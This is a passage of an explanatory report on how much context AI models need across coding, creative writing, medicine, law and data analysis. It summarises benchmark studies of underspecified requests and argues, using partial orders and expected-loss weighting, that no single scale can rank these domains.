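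Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and the other 18 had become new tasks. The researchers deliberately favoured important details when choosing what to leave out, so these counts don't show that most missing details are critical. They also chose how many tasks of each class to keep in the final collection. The table shows that final mix and the average share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts.

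| Collection | Critical, divergent and benign tasks | Complete prompt | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50, 30 and 20 | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 40, 30 and 15 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31, 34 and 35 | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Missing context seems to hurt coding least, but part of coding's advantage comes from the mix of task classes. If MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro had each contained equal numbers of the three classes, the models would have solved about 57% and 71% of the altered tasks, respectively, a gap of 14 points instead of 29. The results for office work are the hardest to interpret because they come from only 13 original tasks, which the models often failed even with complete prompts.

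Whether a detail is critical also depends on the model. Without the missing details, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but it solved 71% when it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without many of those details, solving 45% of the tasks without asking and 48% when it could ask.

The models asked questions less often about code than about online tools. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 63% of its attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks and 12% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% and 11%. GPT-5.2, however, asked in 81% of its coding attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. So although an agent can learn a lot from a project's files, the other models' low rates of asking about code aren't good evidence that the users had nothing useful to add.

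Vague wording hurt performance more than leaving a detail out. In the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in 29.6% of cases when the researchers deleted a detail, but in only 19.2% when they replaced it with a vague phrase. For example, one prompt specified an exact sky blue for a spreadsheet's header cells, and its vague version asked for "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that such phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a deletion may be easier to notice. ClarEval reports similar results for vague terms in programming requests.

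The kind of detail that mattered most differed between collections. In SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals lowered success the most, to between 57% and 64%, depending on the model. In MCP-Atlas, missing goals, constraints and inputs all lowered success to between 31% and 49%, but models still succeeded in 75% to 92% of cases when context was missing. The result for missing context probably comes from only a dozen tasks.

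*AM-Bench* seems to contradict the finding by Pu and colleagues. Gaps in context lowered the share of completed tasks in *AM-Bench* by 51.3 percentage points, almost as much as gaps in the goal did. But the two studies use the word "context" differently. In *AM-Bench*, it appears to include which of several data sources to use, which Pu and colleagues would call an input. Neither study has a category for preferences. Wen and colleagues found that preferences matter less than scope or terminology in research reports, though they often matter most in a speech.

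Even within *AM-Bench*, which gap does the most harm depends on whether one measures task completion or compliance with the user's constraints. When the constraints were missing, agents complied with them in only 4.7% of runs, and most often went wrong by exposing sensitive data. When there were gaps in the goal or the context, agents complied in over 90% of runs, mostly because they stopped before finishing the task and so had fewer chances to violate a constraint.

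### Working out which task the user has in mind

An agent can fail because it misunderstood the request or because it couldn't do the work. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* by ending the test before the work began. "Task alignment" is their term for identifying the task the user intends. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions by someone who can't see the whole situation. Here, the assistant sees the conversation but not the task the user has in mind.

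At each turn, the assistant either asks another question or commits to a task. In a separate conversation, it ranks 15 candidate tasks by how likely each is to be right. It succeeds if the right task is ranked first when it commits, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance.

The Stanford University researchers tested whether 14 models could identify a product on Amazon, a professional task from GDPval, or a task from Terminal-Bench, which involves writing code and running commands on a computer. Another language model played the user and started with a vague, moderate or concrete idea. For a toy digger, the vague version was "I need something to keep him busy", and the concrete one described a small child who loves construction vehicles and is bored by quiet toys. The table gives the average share of conversations in which the models identified the right task.

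| Kind of task | Vague start | Moderate start | Concrete start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Computer tasks | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

The large difference in the last column may come mainly from how the researchers built the lists of candidates, rather than from shoppers having to explain much more than professionals do. For shopping, the candidates were real products from the same Amazon search, so a description of the child could fit several toy diggers. For the other two domains, a language model had rewritten the right task with different details. In one property deal, the alternatives had other addresses, prices and deadlines, so a user who gave the address would rule out most of them.

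The same models took part in all three settings, and their order from quickest to slowest to commit was almost the same each time. GPT-5.4 committed after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, took 6.4 to 8.5. How long a model keeps asking seems to depend mostly on the model rather than the task, so it will probably ask too little in some domains or too much in others.

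Models that were good at identifying the task in one setting tended to be good at it in the others too. The agreement between the three rankings was 0.62, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This skill is partly separate from the ability to do the work. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on an ordinary shopping test with complete requests, but when requests started out vague, they identified the right product in 8% to 54% of conversations.

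Fifty people then took the assistant's place in the shopping test, with concrete starts and five products. They identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. When the models read the people's conversations, their median score rose to 49.5%. The models could evidently infer the product from good answers but hadn't asked the questions needed to get them.

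Success rates also varied widely among the five products. Depending on the model, the assistants identified the right dog treats in 62% to 100% of conversations and the right travel mug in 0% to 8%. Both shopping requests started with the same level of detail, so the average for shopping would be a poor guide to either.

### The comparison that is missing

No study appears to have applied the same method, models and graders to coding, creative writing, medicine, law and data analysis. Huang and colleagues' MT-InfoSeek includes medicine but none of the other four domains. LHAW and the study by Dai and colleagues include coding and some professional work, but not patients' questions about problems such as back pain or requests for family speeches. GDPval covers the most occupations, but its tasks come from experienced professionals, who are much more likely than a tenant or a patient to know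 which facts to include.

A fair comparison would need real user requests from each domain, along with the other information each person could have given. The same models would answer every request with and without that information, and with the same access to files and records. Graders would judge both answers against everything the user had said, using one scale for how much a mistake matters. The study would also need many requests per domain, because requests within a domain can differ as much as the dog treats and the travel mug, which were both among only five shopping requests.

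## Why no single scale orders the domains

Even a fair comparison of all five domains wouldn't settle which one needs the most context, because "most" can mean several things. A wedding speech depends on more facts than the question about ibuprofen, but a wrong guess about ibuprofen can put someone in hospital. The argument against a single ranking has three steps:

1. The need for context has several components, such as the number of missing facts and the harm a wrong guess would do.
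2. One domain ranks above another without dispute only if it is at least as high on every component.
3. Coding, creative writing, medicine, law and data analysis don't line up in that way.

### Five components of need

- The number of missing facts is how many things the assistant would have to learn to give a good answer.
- The harm of a wrong guess ranges from a dull toast to internal bleeding.
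- The chance of a wrong guess is low when most users are alike and high when they differ.
- The difficulty of stating the facts depends on the user. Pasting an error message takes seconds, but describing a sister's sense of humour is hard.
- The cost of later repair is what it takes to put a mistake right once someone notices it.

The first step depends on these quantities being distinct, and they can vary separately. An assistant that guesses ten unrelated facts, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but it is right only half the time when it guesses a single fact that is as likely to be true as false. A more harmful mistake can also be easier to repair. A program that charges 1,000 customers twice does more harm than a wedding speaker who calls the bride by the wrong name, but the company can refund its customers, while the speaker can't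 take the mistake back.

Even the number of missing facts can depend on the user's situation. In the deposit example, a tenant who reports no damage doesn't need to supply the other two facts.

The number of possible answers is a poor guide to how much context a request needs, as the limericks showed, so it isn't on the list. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise classifies "Which continent is the most diverse?" as underspecified, although the question has only a few possible answers.

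### A ranking that needs no weights

*Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide to choosing between options on several criteria, gives choosing a flat as an example of a similar problem. A flat that is larger than another, cheaper and costs less to heat is better on all three criteria, so the renter doesn't have to decide how much an extra room is worth. If it is cheaper but smaller, the choice depends on how much the renter cares about space.

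The same rule can compare requests. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the scores of requests a and b on component i. Then

a ranks at least as high as b if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i.

Request a ranks above request b if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. If each request is higher on some component, the rule leaves the pair unranked. Mathematicians call this a partial order because it can rank some pairs and not others, and they call a set ordered this way a partially ordered set, or poset. The survey *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) counts it as an advantage that such rankings need no weights and avoid the arbitrariness of a single index.

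The scores below are illustrative, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assume that each request arrives in a chat with nothing attached.

| Request | Missing facts | Harm of a wrong guess | Chance of a wrong guess | Difficulty of stating | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the failing test in our date parser | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Write a speech for my sister's wedding | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
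| Can I take ibuprofen for my back pain? | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Did the price change hurt sales? | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The ibuprofen request scores only 1 for the chance of a wrong guess because most people can take the drug safely. The parser request scores 5 because an assistant can't guess code it has never seen.

The rule ranks only one of the ten possible pairs of the five requests. It places the sales request above the parser request because the sales request is at least as high on every component. In the other nine pairs, each request is higher than the other on at least one component.

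Readers may disagree with some of the scores, but it would take large changes to rank the speech against the ibuprofen request. The speech would rank higher only if a bad speech were as harmful as internal bleeding and as hard to put right. Ranking the ibuprofen request higher would mean claiming that its answer depends on as many facts as the speech, that a guess is as likely to be wrong, and that the facts are as hard to describe.

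### Two weightings that reverse the order

A weighted sum of the component scores gives each request a single total. According to *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), any such sum with positive weights respects the partial order, but so do many different rankings. Five requests can be ranked in 120 ways without ties, and 60 of those put the sales request above the parser request.

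Suppose a designer wants to know which users will have to explain the most. The designer weights the number of missing facts and the difficulty of stating them at 3 each, the chance of a wrong guess at 2, and harm and repair at 1 each. A safety team wants to know where a silent guess would be most dangerous, so it weights harm and repair at 3 each, the chance of a wrong guess at 2, and the other two at 1 each. The designer's average for the speech is (3×5 + 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×4 + 1×1) ÷ 10 = 3.8.

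| Request | Designer's average | Safety team's average |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Price change | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Deposit | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Date parser | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Ibuprofen | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The designer ranks the ibuprofen request last and the safety team ranks it first, and both have good reasons for their weights. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they also rest on a judgement that one step of harm matters as much as one step of difficulty. They would also leave the speech, the ibuprofen request and the sales request tied at 3.2.

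The totals also depend on how far apart the scores are. If the safety team persuaded the designer to score internal bleeding 20 for harm instead of 5, the ibuprofen request's total would rise to 4.2 under the designer's weights and overtake the speech's. The partial order wouldn't change, because bleeding was already the worst harm in the table.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, discuss this weakness in economics, where a comparison that holds under one set of weights may be reversed under another plausible set. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines measures of health, education and income. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, found that more than two-thirds of the improvements countries made on the index between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under the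 study's alternative weights.

### Whether the two requests could be equal

Someone who can't say whether the speech or the ibuprofen request needs more context might conclude that they need the same amount. Philosophers have studied this inference in choices between things of value. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) describes incommensurable items as ones that "lack a common measure". Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, use the word for pairs in which neither item is better and the two aren't equally good.

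In an example from Joseph Raz, a person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that doesn't seem right either. The same test works for how much context requests need. If the speech and the ibuprofen request needed equal context, then the speech would need more once it also had to mention an uncle the assistant has never heard of. Hardly anyone would accept that this one detail settles the comparison.

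Not all philosophers accept that the test proves incommensurability. Some think "better" is merely vague, like "bald", so one item may be better or the two may be equal, but it is indeterminate which. Ruth Chang argues that such items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par as creative artists. Neither view gives a ranking of the two requests.

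Andersson and Hsieh also report a more practical view, that a comparison makes sense only if someone specifies in what respect the items are being compared. One career may clearly be better for financial security even if neither is better overall. Requests can likewise be compared by how much explaining they need, as the designer was doing, or by how dangerous it is to guess at them, as the safety team was doing.

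### Requests within one domain

The table has one request from each domain, but other requests from the same domains would have produced very different scores.

| Domain | A request with little to add | A request with a lot to add |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | What is the usual adult dose of ibuprofen? | Should I have an operation on my back? |
| Coding | Write a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates like 2026-05-03. | Design a booking system for our clinic. |
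| Creative writing | Write a limerick. | Write a eulogy for my father. |

The usual dose of a medicine is printed on its packet, but the decision to have an operation depends on the patient's scans, earlier treatments, work and how much pain they are willing to live with. A programmer can work out a date format from one example. To get a booking system built, a clinic has to explain who may book, who may see the records and what happens when a doctor is ill, and it may not have made some of these decisions yet.

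Medicine and creative writing have no fixed order even on a single component, such as the number of missing facts. A request for a eulogy is missing more facts than a question about a drug's usual dose, but a question about an operation is missing more than a request for a limerick. An average for each domain would hide this and would depend on how many requests of each kind were included.

Measurements within coding also vary widely. Richter and Papadakis found that missing information did far more harm on one collection of programming problems than on another. In *AM-Bench*, where an agent succeeds if it finishes a task without breaking the user's constraints, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions. On the same 48 tasks, they succeeded in 33.7% of runs when the constraints were ambiguous and in none when the constraints were missing. The difference between ambiguous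 and missing constraints was therefore almost 34 points. The gap between coding and online tools in the study by Pu and colleagues was about 14 points after allowing for the mix of tasks, although the two studies' methods differ too much for more than a rough comparison.

### The same request from another user or to another assistant

Suppose a pharmacist asks about taking ibuprofen for their own back pain and mentions nearly all the illnesses and medicines that matter. The missing facts might fall from 3 to 1 and the difficulty of stating them from 2 to 1, which lowers the designer's average for the request from 2.7 to 1.8. The harm of a wrong guess remains 5, because ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding in pharmacists too.

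Access to files can change the order more. If the assistant can open the team's code and run the failing test, the parser request might score 1 on everything except harm, where it stays at 2. The other four requests would then score at least as high on every component, so the parser request would rank last whatever the weights. This result applies only to one request with the right files attached. The clinic's booking system would still need many decisions from the user.

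Records of past choices can also replace explanation. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to predict which of three flights a customer would prefer. The agent could see the customer's choices in five earlier rounds, which might show, for example, that they would pay more to avoid a stop. A new customer who wanted the same flight would have to tell the agent.

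The model also matters, as does the software that gives it tools and manages its work. *AM-Bench* tested five models with four such programs. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models with complete instructions but, on average, the two least successful with incomplete ones. Agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply, which could have lowered the scores of models that asked, but the models' average ranking stayed the same when the researchers estimated how much full replies would have helped. Switching from the program OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate with incomplete instructions by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A user who switches assistants may therefore need to give more or less context for the same request.

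### Expected loss as a common scale

Decision theory offers a serious objection to this. An assistant can estimate the expected loss from answering without asking, and that one number reflects all five components. The number of missing facts affects the chance of a wrong guess. Multiplying that chance by the harm and the effort of repair gives the expected loss, and the difficulty of stating the facts is part of the burden of asking. The idea is well established. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz (2000) with treating the choice between acting and asking as a matter of expected utility.

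Dong and colleagues applied this reasoning to tasks with very different stakes. In one, a model had to identify an animal from a list of 100, and a correct answer was worth 1 point. In another, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct answer was worth 10 points. Each question to the user incurred a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 points, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points in the animal task (0.05 ÷ 1), but only 0.5 percentage points in the disease task (0.05 ÷ 10).

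With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat the best alternative rule at the three lowest penalties for asking, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by trial and error. It lost at the two highest penalties because it asked too many questions. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing would have scored 0. The models' estimates of their own chances were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, so the scale was least reliable in the domain with the highest stakes.

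But the researchers simply chose the values of 1 and 10. If they had valued both answers equally, the stakes of the diagnosis would no longer have justified more questions. Foster and colleagues point out that expected utility, like a development index, is mathematically a weighted sum. A single scale of expected loss therefore still includes weights, which are the values it assigns to the outcomes.

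For one user and one assistant, this isn't much of a problem, because the user can set the weights. The system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues lets users set how much they mind reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong result. Someone who wants help with both a speech for Saturday and a sore back can decide which mistake would be worse. The assistant can then rank their requests by expected loss, to the extent that its probabilities are sound.

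Ranking whole domains takes two further pieces of information. Write L(r) for the expected loss from answering request r without asking, s(r) for the share of the domain's requests that are like r, and v(r) for a factor that converts the loss of the person asking into a unit common to everyone. The domain's average is

L(domain) = Σ s(r) · v(r) · L(r).

The mix of requests within each domain can alone reverse a ranking. Suppose the expected loss is 5.2 points for a personal question about ibuprofen, as calculated earlier, 3 for a wedding speech, and zero for a limerick or a question about the usual dose. If half of all creative requests are for speeches and the rest are for limericks, creative writing averages 1.5. Medicine averages 0.52 if a tenth of its questions are personal and 4.68 if nine-tenths are. A website that explains drug leaflets and a chat service for patients could therefore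 correctly rank the two domains in opposite orders for their own users.

That calculation also assumed that a point means the same to everybody, so v(r) is always 1. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether well-being can be compared between people. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, takes a position between assuming exact comparisons and allowing none. Approximate comparisons would be enough for the clearest cases, since almost anyone would find internal bleeding worse than giving a dull speech. They help less with a lost deposit, which may annoy one tenant but prevent another from getting their next home.

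A group can sometimes decide without comparing anyone's welfare, for example by voting. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) rejects the narrow claim that social choice requires such comparisons, but defends a broader version. A vote on which domain needs the most context would record the voters' opinions, which could change even if the requests did not.

A single company can avoid both difficulties. Suppose its staff use an assistant for code, contracts and adverts, and correct every mistake themselves. The company can count the requests and measure the losses by the working hours spent on corrections.

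| Work | Requests per week | Share guessed wrong | Time to correct | Expected loss per request | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 400 | 20% | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 40 hours |
| Contracts | 20 | 5% | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Adverts | 80 | 50% | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 hours |

The firm can now rank the domains, but the order depends on what the ranking is for. Someone sending a single request should take the most care with a contract, where leaving out context wastes half an hour on average. A manager who can improve only one kind of request should start with code, where missing context wastes four times as many hours a week as it does with contracts. The figures would need updating if the firm changed its assistant or gave it access to more files.
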